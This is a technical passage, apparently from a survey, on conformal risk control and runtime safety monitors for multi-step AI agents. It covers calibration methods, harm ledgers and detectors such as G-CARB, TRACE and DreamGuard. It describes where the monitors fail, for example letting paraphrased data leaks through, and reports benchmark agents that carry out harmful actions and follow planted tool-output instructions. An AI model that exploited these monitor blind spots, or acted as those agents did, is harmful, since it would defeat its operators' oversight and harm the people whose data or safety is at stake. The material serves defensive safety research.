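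Conformal methods can use the same weights. For a loss of at most B, the calibration rule from conformal risk control becomes

$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}\,B + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} \le \alpha ,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of calibration case i and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case. If all weights are equal and B is 1, this is the original rule.

The method was first developed for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extended it to feedback loops. In protein design, for example, a laboratory trains a model on proteins it has measured and uses the model to choose which proteins to make next. The new inputs then depend on the calibration data, which ordinary covariate shift doesn't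 allow.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) goes further and covers many rounds, in which each new input may depend on everything observed before. It proves that a weighted conformal guarantee exists for any joint distribution of the data, exchangeable or not. Exchangeability only makes the weights easy to calculate. In general, calculating a weight requires a sum over all possible orders of the data, and just 20 cases have more than two billion billion orders. The paper's experiments on protein design and on choosing training data therefore use approximate weights that account for only the last few rounds of feedback. These weights also rest on the assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed, which the general proof doesn't need.

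### Why the weights fail over long episodes

Reweighting a whole episode means multiplying the ratios of all its steps. The probability of an episode is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the environment responds. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{episode})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{episode})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

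Here $s_t$ is the state at step t and $a_t$ is the action. The developer needs no model of the server, but the weight can become very large because it multiplies the ratios from every step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 100-step episode, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

The conformal rule has to allow for the largest weight $w_{\text{new}}$ that a new episode might have. If the logged episodes have an average weight of 1 and contain no failures, a limit of 1% requires at least $99 \times w_{\text{new}}$ of them. Without shift, 99 episodes are enough, but with a largest weight of 13,800 the developer needs about 1.4 million.

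Such extreme weights are rare, and an estimate that only has to be right on average is affected less. Suppose the old agent chooses between two commands with equal probability at every step, and the new agent picks the first one 55% of the time. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9. The standard measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted episodes that would give an equally precise average. Here it falls by a factor of 1.01 per step, so 1,000 logged episodes are equivalent to about 370 unweighted ones after 100 steps, and 21,000 are equivalent to one after 1,000 steps. Half of those 21,000 episodes have weights below 0.007, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few episodes with huge weights, which the log may not contain.

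### Conformal policy control

Conformal policy control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, uses the weights to find the boldest policy whose risk the old data can support, rather than to estimate the risk of a fixed new policy. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a user's question, takes one action, and incurs a loss.

The method needs a safe policy whose expected loss is already at or below the limit α, such as a previous version of the agent or a cautious default. It also needs an optimised policy, which may come from any kind of training and may be unsafe. To combine them, the method caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

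Suppose an agent can change a setting by using the standard tool, writing a script or editing the database directly. The standard tool never does damage, a script does damage 2% of the time, and a direct edit does damage 10% of the time. The safe policy chooses these methods with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, respectively, and the optimised policy with 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Cap β | Standard tool | Script | Direct edit | Expected damage |
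|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less (safe policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 10 or more (optimised policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.6% |

If the developer tolerates damage in 2% of rounds, the right cap is 1. In practice, nobody knows the damage rates, so the method estimates them from the safe policy's log:

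1. Start with a very low cap, at which the capped policy is the same as the safe one.
2. Weight each logged loss by the capped policy's probability of that action divided by its probability under the policies that produced the log.
3. Calculate the weighted average, adding the largest possible loss with the largest weight that the new action could have.
4. If the result is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Stop at the first cap that fails and use the last one that passed.

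Searching upwards from the safe policy matters because the estimated risk can rise and then fall again as the cap increases. A developer who picked the highest cap with an acceptable estimate would tend to choose one whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

The agent then has to draw actions from the capped policy. A language model has too many possible answers to sum all their probabilities, so Prinster and colleagues use rejection sampling. When β is low, the software draws an answer from the safe policy and divides the optimised policy's probability for that answer by β times the safe policy's. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. With a cap of 1, the software in the example would accept the standard tool 29% of the time and the other two actions every time, needing two draws on average. When β is high, drawing from the optimised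 policy is more efficient.

### Three experiments and their limits

One of the three main experiments, on medical question answering, doesn't involve a changing policy. A filter removed low-confidence claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below each target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

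In the other two experiments, the agent's own choices affect the data it sees next. In active learning, a model chooses which records to learn from next. Prinster and colleagues used datasets on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, and marked some records as forbidden. The model prefers records it is uncertain about, and these tend to be the forbidden ones. Conformal policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% limit and also reduced the model's prediction error, in some cases to below the error without any control.

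In the last experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic stand-in for protein design, where many possible sequences were invalid. Without control, the share of invalid proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, the developers could set this share through α. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

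These limits are far looser than a safety guarantee needs. A 60% limit is sensible for protein sequences because an invalid one wastes one test. The 1,000-step agent, however, may fail at only 0.001% of its steps if the error budget is divided equally. None of the three experiments shows how bold a policy the method could certify near that level.

The theorem itself also becomes weak at low limits. It bounds the expected loss by

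$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

where ε is now the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. If the cap changes by 1% on average and B is 1, a limit of 20% becomes at most 20.8%, which hardly matters. A limit of 0.001% becomes about 1%, a thousand times the target. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which nobody can compute for realistic amounts of data. Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee holds only approximately for the method as they ran it.

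The method requires the safe policy to give some probability to every action the new policy might take. For an agent that may defer, the obvious safe policy is to defer every time, which fails this requirement. Its log has no information about other actions, so the weights are undefined. Meeting the requirement could mean letting the agent delete files at random in 1% of its logged decisions, which few operators would accept.

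### From rounds to episodes

Conformal policy control bounds the expected loss of one round, averaged over contexts and calibration data. If every round of an episode met a limit of 0.001%, the 1,000-step agent would stay within its error budget. But the guarantee assumes a stable distribution of contexts. A medical chatbot roughly meets this assumption, because its answer to one patient has little effect on the next patient's question. When an agent works on a server, its last action largely determines the next context. The agent in the two-decision example would pass calibration at its first decision, which is harmless, and the damage would appear only in the contexts that follow.

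A developer can avoid this by treating the whole episode as one round and its sequence of actions as one action, with a loss of 1 if the episode contains a failure. The product formula then gives the correct weights, provided that the server would respond to the same actions in the same way, but the cap now applies to the product of all the ratios. With a cap of 2, the new policy can make any episode at most twice as likely as the safe policy does. If it spreads its changes evenly over 1,000 steps, it can raise the probability of each action by only 0.07%. If it differs from the safe policy only at the 20 steps that can do permanent damage, it can raise the probability of each action at those steps by about 3.5%.

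## Calibrating on whole episodes

Split conformal prediction needs one score per case and assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A case can be a complete episode, scored on everything that happened in it. The steps inside an episode may then depend on one another in any way, because only whole episodes need to be exchangeable. Calibrating each step more carefully is no substitute, because it doesn't guarantee that the whole episode is calibrated (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

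Changing the unit deals with dependence but, as the server example showed, not with policy-induced shift.

### The worst step as the score

Ren and colleagues avoided both problems in KnowNo's multi-step tasks. For each calibration episode, someone labels the right action at every step. The episode's confidence is the lowest confidence the model gave to the right action at any step. If the model gave the right actions confidences of 0.92, 0.60 and 0.85, the episode's confidence is 0.60 and its score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The developer sorts these scores and sets the threshold q̂ to the score at the usual conformal position.

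This produces a prediction set of whole action sequences. A sequence belongs to the set if its lowest confidence is at least 1 − q̂, and the right sequence belongs to it with the chosen probability. A robot can't compute such a set in advance, because it sees each new situation only after acting in the previous one. But the lowest of several numbers is at least 1 − q̂ exactly when every one of them is:

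$$\min_t \hat f(x_t)_{y_t} \ge 1-\hat q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat f(x_t)_{y_t} \ge 1-\hat q \ \text{ for every } t .$$

Here $\hat f(x_t)_{y_t}$ is the model's confidence in action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$. The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step, using only what it has seen so far. Ren and colleagues write that earlier conformal methods for robots gave guarantees that held only on average over time, relied on a union bound, or needed extra calibration data.

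### Why the robot's choices don't break the guarantee

Every situation in a calibration episode arises after only correct actions. A new run visits such situations only while the robot keeps acting correctly, so Ren and colleagues consider the possible prediction sets at each step. If the set contains only the right action, the robot takes it. If it also contains other actions, the mentor picks the right one. Either way, the run stays on the path that the calibration episodes followed. If the set lacks the right action, the run may leave that path, but it already counts as a failure. The first failure therefore always happens on the calibrated path, and calibration limits how often it happens. The analysis of behaviour cloning uses the same argument, since an imitator stays in the expert's states until its first mistake.

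KnowNo therefore avoids the shift in the server example if every step has a single right action. The path is then the same at every threshold, whether the robot or the mentor chooses that action.

Many tasks have several acceptable actions, and then the path again depends on who chooses. If someone asks for a soda, the robot may bring either the Coke or the Sprite. Ren and colleagues build the calibration path by following, at each step, the acceptable action that the model ranks highest. When the robot asks for help, it lists its options in order of confidence, and the mentor has to pick the first acceptable one. If the mentor picks the Sprite when the model ranks the Coke higher, the choice is acceptable but the run leaves the calibrated path. This rule is hard to follow when supervising a server agent, because an administrator will tend to answer with the command they would have used.

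### Fifty runs with a robot arm

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items to suit a simulated person. The person liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit, and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the prompt revealed only some of these preferences. The target was success in 75% of runs. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods would plan equally well, then ran each 50 times on the real arm.

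| | KnowNo | Simple Set | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Runs completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average number of options kept | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a request for help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Runs with a request for help | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because 38 successes in 50 runs are compatible with any true success rate between about 62% and 87%. Some runs with a correct plan still failed. The guarantee assumes that the text prompt describes the objects correctly, that the arm can carry out every planned action and that the mentor always answers faithfully.

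The robot asked for help in nearly every run, although its target allowed a quarter of runs to fail. The 1,000-step agent has a target 25 times as strict and far longer episodes. If it also asked at 58% of its steps, the mentor would answer 580 questions per episode. A mentor who gives one harmful answer in 1,000 would cause a failure in 44% of episodes.

### What a long episode does to the threshold

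Calibrating on whole episodes doesn't always make the agent ask for help less often. If the scores at different steps are independent and identically distributed, the threshold is nearly the same as under a union bound that splits the allowed risk equally across steps, so the agent would ask about as often.

Calibrating on whole episodes improves on the union bound when the hard steps fall in the same episodes. Suppose the agent misreads the task in 0.5% of episodes and then gives the right action a confidence of only 1% at every step. In all other episodes, it gives the right action at least 80%. Under the union bound, each step may fail only 0.001% of the time, but 0.5% of all steps belong to misread episodes. The threshold therefore has to admit actions with a confidence of 1%, and the agent defers at almost every step. With enough calibration episodes, the worst-step threshold doesn't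 have to cover the misread ones, because 0.5% is within the 1% target. The agent then keeps only actions with a confidence of at least 80%. Two actions can't both reach 80%, so it never has to choose between options, and it fails in 0.5% of episodes. The developer doesn't need to know in advance that the hard steps cluster.

Wrong labels push the threshold close to 1, as they do in step-by-step calibration. If labelers get 0.1% of steps wrong, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one wrong label. The agent would then defer nearly every decision, no matter how many episodes the developer collected.

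### Matching the score to the failure

In *PASC*, Varun Kotte uses the same idea for pipelines of language-processing models. Each stage has a score that is high when the model did badly, and the pipeline's score is the maximum over the stages. This is equivalent to KnowNo's score, because one minus the lowest confidence equals the highest value of one minus the confidence. The multi-step theorem of Ren and colleagues provides joint coverage, although Kotte writes that KnowNo doesn't handle it and presents the reduction to a single score as new.

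Kotte argues for the maximum because it is the only score of its kind that stays below a threshold exactly when every stage does. A sum or an average could look acceptable even if one stage did very badly. If no scores tie, the probability that all stages stay below the threshold also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

Kotte's experiments measure the pipeline's confidence rather than its accuracy. The pipeline's three stages find names in a sentence, link each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assign it a type such as person or place. With 1,000 calibration sentences and a target of 90%, the reported joint coverage was 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate calibration of each stage. But each stage's score measures the model's confidence in its own top answer, whether or not that answer is right. The 96.4% is therefore the share of sentences on which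 the pipeline was confident enough to pass, which can include sentences it got wrong.

The calibration and test sentences also seem to have differed. When Kotte pooled them for the first stage and split them again at random, coverage averaged 90.2%, compared with 86.0% on the original split. At a target of 80%, the joint method's coverage was only 76.6%.

The maximum suits tasks in which every step must succeed. In the question-answering systems that Zhou and colleagues studied, the right answer needs to appear only once, so they score each question by the highest confidence it reached at any turn before the system stopped. If only the final output matters, a developer can ignore the intermediate steps. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues let three models debate a multiple-choice question, average their stated probabilities and calibrate only the average. The system acts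 if the prediction set contains one answer and defers if it contains several. At a 5% error rate, the system intercepted 81.9% of the cases in which the models had agreed on a wrong answer.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate a different decision, which is whether to accept the result of a run or to intervene. Intervening can mean abstaining, searching again or sending the case to a person. Their agents retrieve documents, call tools and write an answer. During the run, each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the confidence in a retrieved document. Afterwards, a person or an automatic check records whether the step actually failed. The step scores $S_j$ combine into a score for the run:

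$$S = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T} (1 - S_j) .$$

Step scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a run score of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.32. One very risky step can make the run's score high, and so can many slightly risky ones. A 1,000-step run with a score of 0.005 at every step gets 0.993, while a short run with one step at 0.9 and no other risk gets 0.9. When episodes are long and vary in length, the combined score may therefore mostly measure length. The guarantee would still hold, but the rule would reject long runs whether or not they were dangerous.

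The agent's result is accepted if S is at most a threshold λ, so here a higher λ accepts more runs. The loss of a calibration run is 1 if the rule accepts the run and any of its steps failed, and 0 otherwise. The developer applies conformal risk control to runs instead of single cases and takes the largest λ it allows. The same proof applies, so if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that the rule accepts it and it contains a failure is at most α. With 99 calibration runs and a limit of 1%, the rule may not accept any calibration run that failed, so the threshold must be below the lowest score among the failed runs.

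### Failures that the final answer hides

Opoku and Banahene also show why checking only the final answer isn't enough. The risk of a run splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{accepted and failed}) = P(\text{accepted, answer wrong}) + P(\text{accepted, answer fine, earlier step failed}) .$$

Calibrating on the final answer controls only the risk of a wrong answer. An agent may correctly report that it has moved all the records to the new server, even though it deleted the only backup on the way. Suppose an operator accepts 60 of 100 runs, and among the accepted runs two have a wrong result and five have a correct result but a deleted backup. Measured over all 100 runs, the risk is 2% if the operator checks only the results, but the real risk is 7%.

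Their experiments compare three rules, each calibrated for a limit of 8%, on tasks harder than those in the calibration data. The table gives the share of runs that each rule accepted and that contained a failure.

| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run | Whole run, adjusted for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
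| Retrieval from a public question set | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering with a support check | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live retrieval and tool use | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Calibration on the final answer exceeded the risk limit every time. Calibration on whole runs did much better in four experiments, but in the live one the risk was nearly three times the permitted level. There, an agent searched public text passages, sometimes called a counting tool and checked whether its answer had support. In the second half, Opoku and Banahene added misleading passages, weakened the search and set more tool tasks. This meant the new runs were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, and treating each run as one case does not correct for that. None of the experiments used a commercial language model, so they test the statistics more than the behaviour of current agents.

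The drift adjustment gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones, and it makes the threshold stricter when few do. It kept the live experiment within the limit by intervening in 86.4% of the harder runs. In a check on simulated data, the measured risk after the change was only 0.3%, but the method had intervened in 97.7% of runs. The theory behind the adjustment adds a margin for the estimated drift, and the median margin in the simulated check was 67.5 percentage points. With that margin, the guarantee would limit the risk to roughly 75%, which is useless. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer support strong claims.

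### How many accepted runs may fail

The theorem limits the share of all runs that the rule accepts and that contain a failure. An operator who relies on an accepted run needs to know something else, namely how often accepted runs fail:

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted and failed})}{P(\text{accepted})} .$$

As with single decisions, a 5% limit on runs that are both accepted and failed allows half of the accepted runs to fail if the rule accepts only 10% of runs. In the live experiment, the drift-adjusted rule accepted 13.6% of the harder runs, and 5.5% of the harder runs were both accepted and failed, so about 40% of the accepted runs contained a failure. Among runs accepted by the rule that used only final answers, about 81% contained a failure.

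The 1,000-step agent's target is to fail in at most 1% of episodes. If a mentor who makes no errors handles the rejected episodes, this target limits the joint probability that an episode is accepted and fails. The agent could meet it by accepting only 1% of its episodes and failing in all of them. A developer should therefore report the acceptance rate next to the guarantee, and preferably also limit the failure rate among accepted episodes.

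Limiting that rate is harder. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the denominator, the number of accepted runs, which is random and changes with the threshold. Ordinary conformal risk control avoids the problem by bounding the loss over all cases. Several recent methods try to limit the rate among accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases the model answers and another to set the size of the prediction set for those cases. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also aims to control errors among the cases where a model is used.

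A developer can also count failures directly. If 299 independent episodes contain no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer has to fix the threshold before seeing these episodes, and all 299 must be accepted episodes, so a rule that accepts one episode in ten needs about 3,000 in total. Comparing several thresholds on the same episodes requires more of them, because each comparison is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among 20 thresholds roughly doubles the requirement, to about 600 accepted episodes without a failure.

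### Rejecting a run doesn't undo it

ToolChain-CRC's loss is zero for every run that the rule rejects. This makes sense when the run only produces an answer, because nobody has to use a rejected answer. But if an agent deletes the only backup at step 200 and the rule rejects the run at step 1,000, the loss is zero even though the backup is gone. KnowNo avoids this problem because it decides before each action.

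One remedy is to let the agent work on a copy of the server and transfer the changes only after the rule accepts the run. This doesn't work for effects outside the copy, such as emails or payments.

Another remedy is to change the loss. The software can score each action before executing it and hand the rest of the episode to the mentor as soon as the next action would push the combined score above λ. The loss is then 1 if the agent carried out a harmful action before the handover. The combined score never falls as steps are added, so a higher λ lets the agent go at least as far. The loss therefore never falls as λ rises, and conformal risk control applies.

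To calibrate this rule, the developer runs the agent without any handover on a copy of the server and finds where each λ would have stopped it. A monitored run is identical to an unmonitored one up to that point, so the threshold causes no shift. This holds only if the agent doesn't resume after the mentor takes over, because the mentor's actions would lead to states missing from the calibration episodes. Opoku and Banahene themselves use an alarm that can stop a run midway, which rests on a different kind of statistical evidence.

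### When the old episodes no longer count

A new version of the agent generally needs new calibration episodes, because it acts differently and reaches different states. KnowNo is a partial exception when every step has a single right action, because the recorded path then doesn't depend on the model. The developer can show the old situations to the new model and recompute its confidence in the right actions, although someone has to check the labels again because the new model may propose different options. If several actions are acceptable, the path follows the model's ranking, so the developer has to record it again.

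The guarantee also does not cover longer episodes. Suppose the developer calibrated a 1% limit on episodes of 1,000 steps and the agent now runs for 2,000. If the second thousand steps are like the first, the union bound limits failures to at most 2% of episodes. If they are harder, for example because the agent no longer takes an early instruction into account, the old data give no limit on the failure rate.

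The mix of tasks matters even if the agent and the tasks stay the same. Suppose 90% of the calibration episodes reorganise files and 10% migrate databases, and the agent fails in 0.2% of the file episodes and 8% of the migrations. Its overall failure rate is 0.98%, just within the target. If users start to request migrations in 30% of episodes, the rate rises to about 2.5%. Calibrating file tasks and migrations separately would prevent this, but each kind would then need its own set of calibration episodes.

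### How much data a 1% target needs

Calibrating on whole episodes takes far fewer cases than calibrating on single decisions. A 1% limit on whole episodes requires at least 99 episodes, whereas dividing that limit equally among 1,000 steps requires at least 99,999 separate decisions. The number of labels, however, depends on what someone has to record about each episode.

| Calibration method | One case | Minimum cases | Labels |
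|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 1,000 steps | One decision | 99,999 | 99,999 right actions |
| Worst-step score, all steps | One episode | 99 | 99,000 right actions |
| Worst-step score, 20 dangerous steps | One episode | 99 | 1,980 right actions |
| Accept or intervene | One episode | 99 | 99 verdicts |

If someone has to label the right action at every step, the two approaches take almost the same amount of work. The same is true if only 20 steps per episode can do permanent damage and the agent always takes the other 980 on its own, since giving 20 steps equal shares of the risk requires 1,999 decisions. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones. At the single-step speed, 99,000 steps would take about 370 hours, and judging a command on a live server probably takes longer than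 choosing between two bowls.

Calibrating on whole episodes has an advantage even with the same number of labels. Ordinary calibration on steps assumes that the 99,999 decisions are exchangeable with the new one, and drawing them independently would mean taking one decision from each of 99,999 episodes. The worst-step method uses every step of 99 episodes and allows any dependence among the steps within an episode.

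As with single decisions, a calibration set of the minimum size is too small to rely on. The developer needs 459 independent episodes to be 99% confident of meeting the limit with the highest score as the threshold. That means labeling 459,000 steps if every step needs a label.

The large saving comes only when one verdict per episode is enough. For the 1,000-step agent, a script could compare the server's files and backups before and after each run and report whether anything was permanently lost. The script would have to recognise every kind of irreversible failure, because the guarantee covers only the failures that the verdicts record.

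## Harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps

Suppose the 1,000-step agent reads a customer's record to check that it arrived on the new server, summarises the record in a progress note, and later emails the note to an outside contractor. The agent has permission for all three actions, and a person who checked each one separately would approve it. Together, though, the actions send the customer's data outside the company, and nobody can get it back.

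The union bound adds up step error rates to bound the episode failure rate, which is valid only if every failed episode contains a failed step. When harm builds up over harmless-looking steps, an episode can fail even if every step error rate is zero. Calibrating on whole episodes doesn't help if the loss depends on step labels. ToolChain-CRC, for example, counts an accepted run as a failure only if at least one of its steps failed.

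The union bound holds again if the labeler judges each action given everything before it. The email then counts as the failed step because it completes the leak. But the labeler has to read the whole episode up to that point, and so does any check meant to stop the email.

### How agents miss harm that no screen shows

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built a benchmark of such cases for agents that operate a computer through its screen. If I is the user's instruction and $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ are the screens the agent reads, each task satisfies

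$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \quad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \quad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \ldots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. According to the client's record, on another page, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A language model couldn't tell the dangerous booking from a harmless version of the same task when it received only one of these pages, but it nearly always could when it received all the pages.

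The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. They had opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence of the instruction, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, completed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations also finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions. Every task contained a trap, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause such harm in ordinary work.

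*SciTrace* (2026) examines runs by scientific agents in which a tool monitor approved every call but GPT-4o judged the complete run unsafe. A check that compared the sequence of calls with known dangerous patterns caught 78.8% of these runs, though GPT-4o's verdicts may be wrong.

### A loss defined on the sequence

An episode's loss can instead depend on what the agent has done so far. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) judges a coding agent's run by its commands and the changes it leaves in the workspace. Resetting a database may be routine in development but disastrous in production, so the command alone doesn't determine whether the reset was harmful.

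Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, turn this idea into a loss that works with conformal risk control, called a harm ledger. The developer lists the harmful events in advance, and the ledger is 1 if any of them has occurred in the executed part of the episode and 0 otherwise. An event may involve several steps, such as an outgoing message that contains data from an earlier private read. Once an event has occurred, the ledger stays at 1 even if the agent later repairs the damage.

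The basic method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), scores each action between 0 and 1 before the agent executes it. If the score exceeds a threshold λ, the agent stops and a person or an isolated test environment takes over. To calibrate λ, the developer replays recorded episodes that ran without this check, as for the rule that hands an episode to the mentor midway. The developer finds the ledger's value at the point where each candidate threshold would have stopped each episode, and applies conformal risk control to these values. The probability that a new episode contains a listed event before the agent stops is then at most α.

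Like the earlier guarantees on whole episodes, this one is marginal and assumes that new episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones. The developer must fix the ledger, the scoring rule and the candidate thresholds before calibration. The gate must also not influence the agent before stopping it, because even a warning could change the agent's next actions and make the recorded episodes unrepresentative of new ones.

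### What the graph does

The G in G-CARB stands for a graph whose nodes are the episode's executed steps and the proposed action. The graph only determines which earlier steps the scoring rule uses. A single risk budget covers the whole episode and isn't divided among parts of the graph, and the ledger counts events in every executed step.

A line connects an earlier step to a later one if, for example, both refer to the same file, the later step declares the earlier one's data as its input, or the later step repeats distinctive text from the earlier result. If the agent proposes to send something out and a path leads from a private source to that action, the scoring rule receives all the steps on such paths. Otherwise, it receives the proposed action and the steps that lead to it.

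The scoring rule adds fixed weights. Suppose the agent wants to upload a public file to an outside site after reading an unrelated private record, and no other features apply. The upload scores 0.37. A rule that used the full history would add 0.26 for the private record, for a total of 0.63. G-CARB leaves that record out, so the score stays at 0.37. If the upload contained the private data, it would score 0.99 under either rule. With a threshold of 0.5, G-CARB would allow the harmless upload and stop the leak, while the full-history rule would stop both.

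A gate without the relevant history has to stop harmless work. Suppose that one in ten episodes ends in a harmful upload, and the rest end in a harmless one that gets the same scores at every step. The gate then allows both kinds of upload with the same probability, q, and the episode failure rate is 0.1q. Keeping that rate at or below 1% requires q to be at most 10%, so the gate must also block at least 90% of the harmless uploads.

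### Results for G-CARB

Yu and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs may contain planted malicious instructions. They had 984 episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The ledger recorded harm in 13% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22% of Qwen3's. For each of 200 random splits, Yu and colleagues calibrated on half the episodes and tested on the other half.

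A limit on the rate of harmful steps can fail to reduce the share of episodes that contain harm. In one test with a 5% limit, Qwen2.5's average rate of harmful steps was 2.7%, but 13.3% of its episodes contained harm, the same as without a gate.

Calibrating on the ledger kept the average episode failure rate below the budget. At a 5% budget, 3.5% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 4.1% of Qwen3's contained harm, but the gate stopped about half of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99% of Qwen3's. At a 2.5% budget, Qwen2.5 finished 0.8% of its tasks by itself, compared with 43.6% without a gate. The 1,000-step agent's 1% target is even stricter, though planted attacks make harm far more common in AgentDojo than an ordinary operator would expect.

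The AgentDojo results give no evidence that the graph itself helps. At a 5% budget, using about half the records in the full history raised the share of tasks that Qwen2.5 finished by itself by about 10 percentage points, but a random selection of the same number of records did about as well. Leaving out private records lowers the score whether or not they are relevant.

The graph did help in tests that Yu and colleagues built for the purpose. One set contained 80 leaks and 240 harmless look-alikes, such as private reads followed by an unrelated public message. All the gates stopped every leak. G-CARB stopped none of the look-alikes, while the full-history rule stopped a third and random selection stopped two thirds. The scoring rule gives the most weight to a path from a private source to an outgoing action. That path is what distinguishes these leaks from the look-alikes, so other kinds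 of harm would be a harder test.

The main weakness is that paraphrased data may go undetected. In the customer-record example, if the agent summarises the record in its own words and leaves out any identifier, the graph may contain no line from the record to the email. When Yu and colleagues removed both the data labels and the exact matching text from the evidence, the gate let every leak through. Their ledger looks for an exact copy of a planted marker, so it could also miss a paraphrased leak, leaving the calculated risk below the limit.

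### TRACE and DreamGuard

Other detectors learn from labelled episodes what dangerous sequences look like, so nobody has to list the relevant events in advance. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier that reads a complete record and labels it safe or unsafe. A compressor, which is a language model with a small trainable part, condenses the record into 16 vectors. A second model, the reader, then labels the record using both the vectors and the original. The vectors are meant to bring together weak signs of danger from distant steps, while the original record preserves the details.

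Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and two other detectors on three benchmarks, using four underlying models. TRACE was the most accurate in every comparison. Its largest gain over the best alternative was 12.6 percentage points, on Pre-Ex-Bench, which tests how well detectors recognize risky planned actions. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, its gains over MAGE, a detector that updates a short memory after each step, were much smaller on two of the three benchmarks.

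| Benchmark | MAGE accuracy | TRACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.6% | 93.4% |

Accuracy combines missed harm with false alarms, two errors that affect an operator very differently. On ASSEBench, TRACE missed 11% to 15% of the unsafe runs, depending on the underlying model.

In a separate test, TRACE's safety rate fell only from 79% to 76% as texts grew to more than 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. The test sorted each text's paragraphs from most to least relevant, so it measures how well a detector copes with added irrelevant text but barely tests how it handles evidence scattered over a long episode. R-Judge's runs average only two or three turns. TRACE also compresses a whole record at once, so its verdict on a finished episode comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

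DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before it runs. It keeps a summary of the episode in a fixed-size set of numbers, updates it at every step, and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It uses the prediction to calculate two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up over the episode. It smooths the second score over recent steps so that several weak signs can add up. It then lets the action run, holds it or blocks it. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

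Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, then reused the thresholds unchanged on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with an intervention | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
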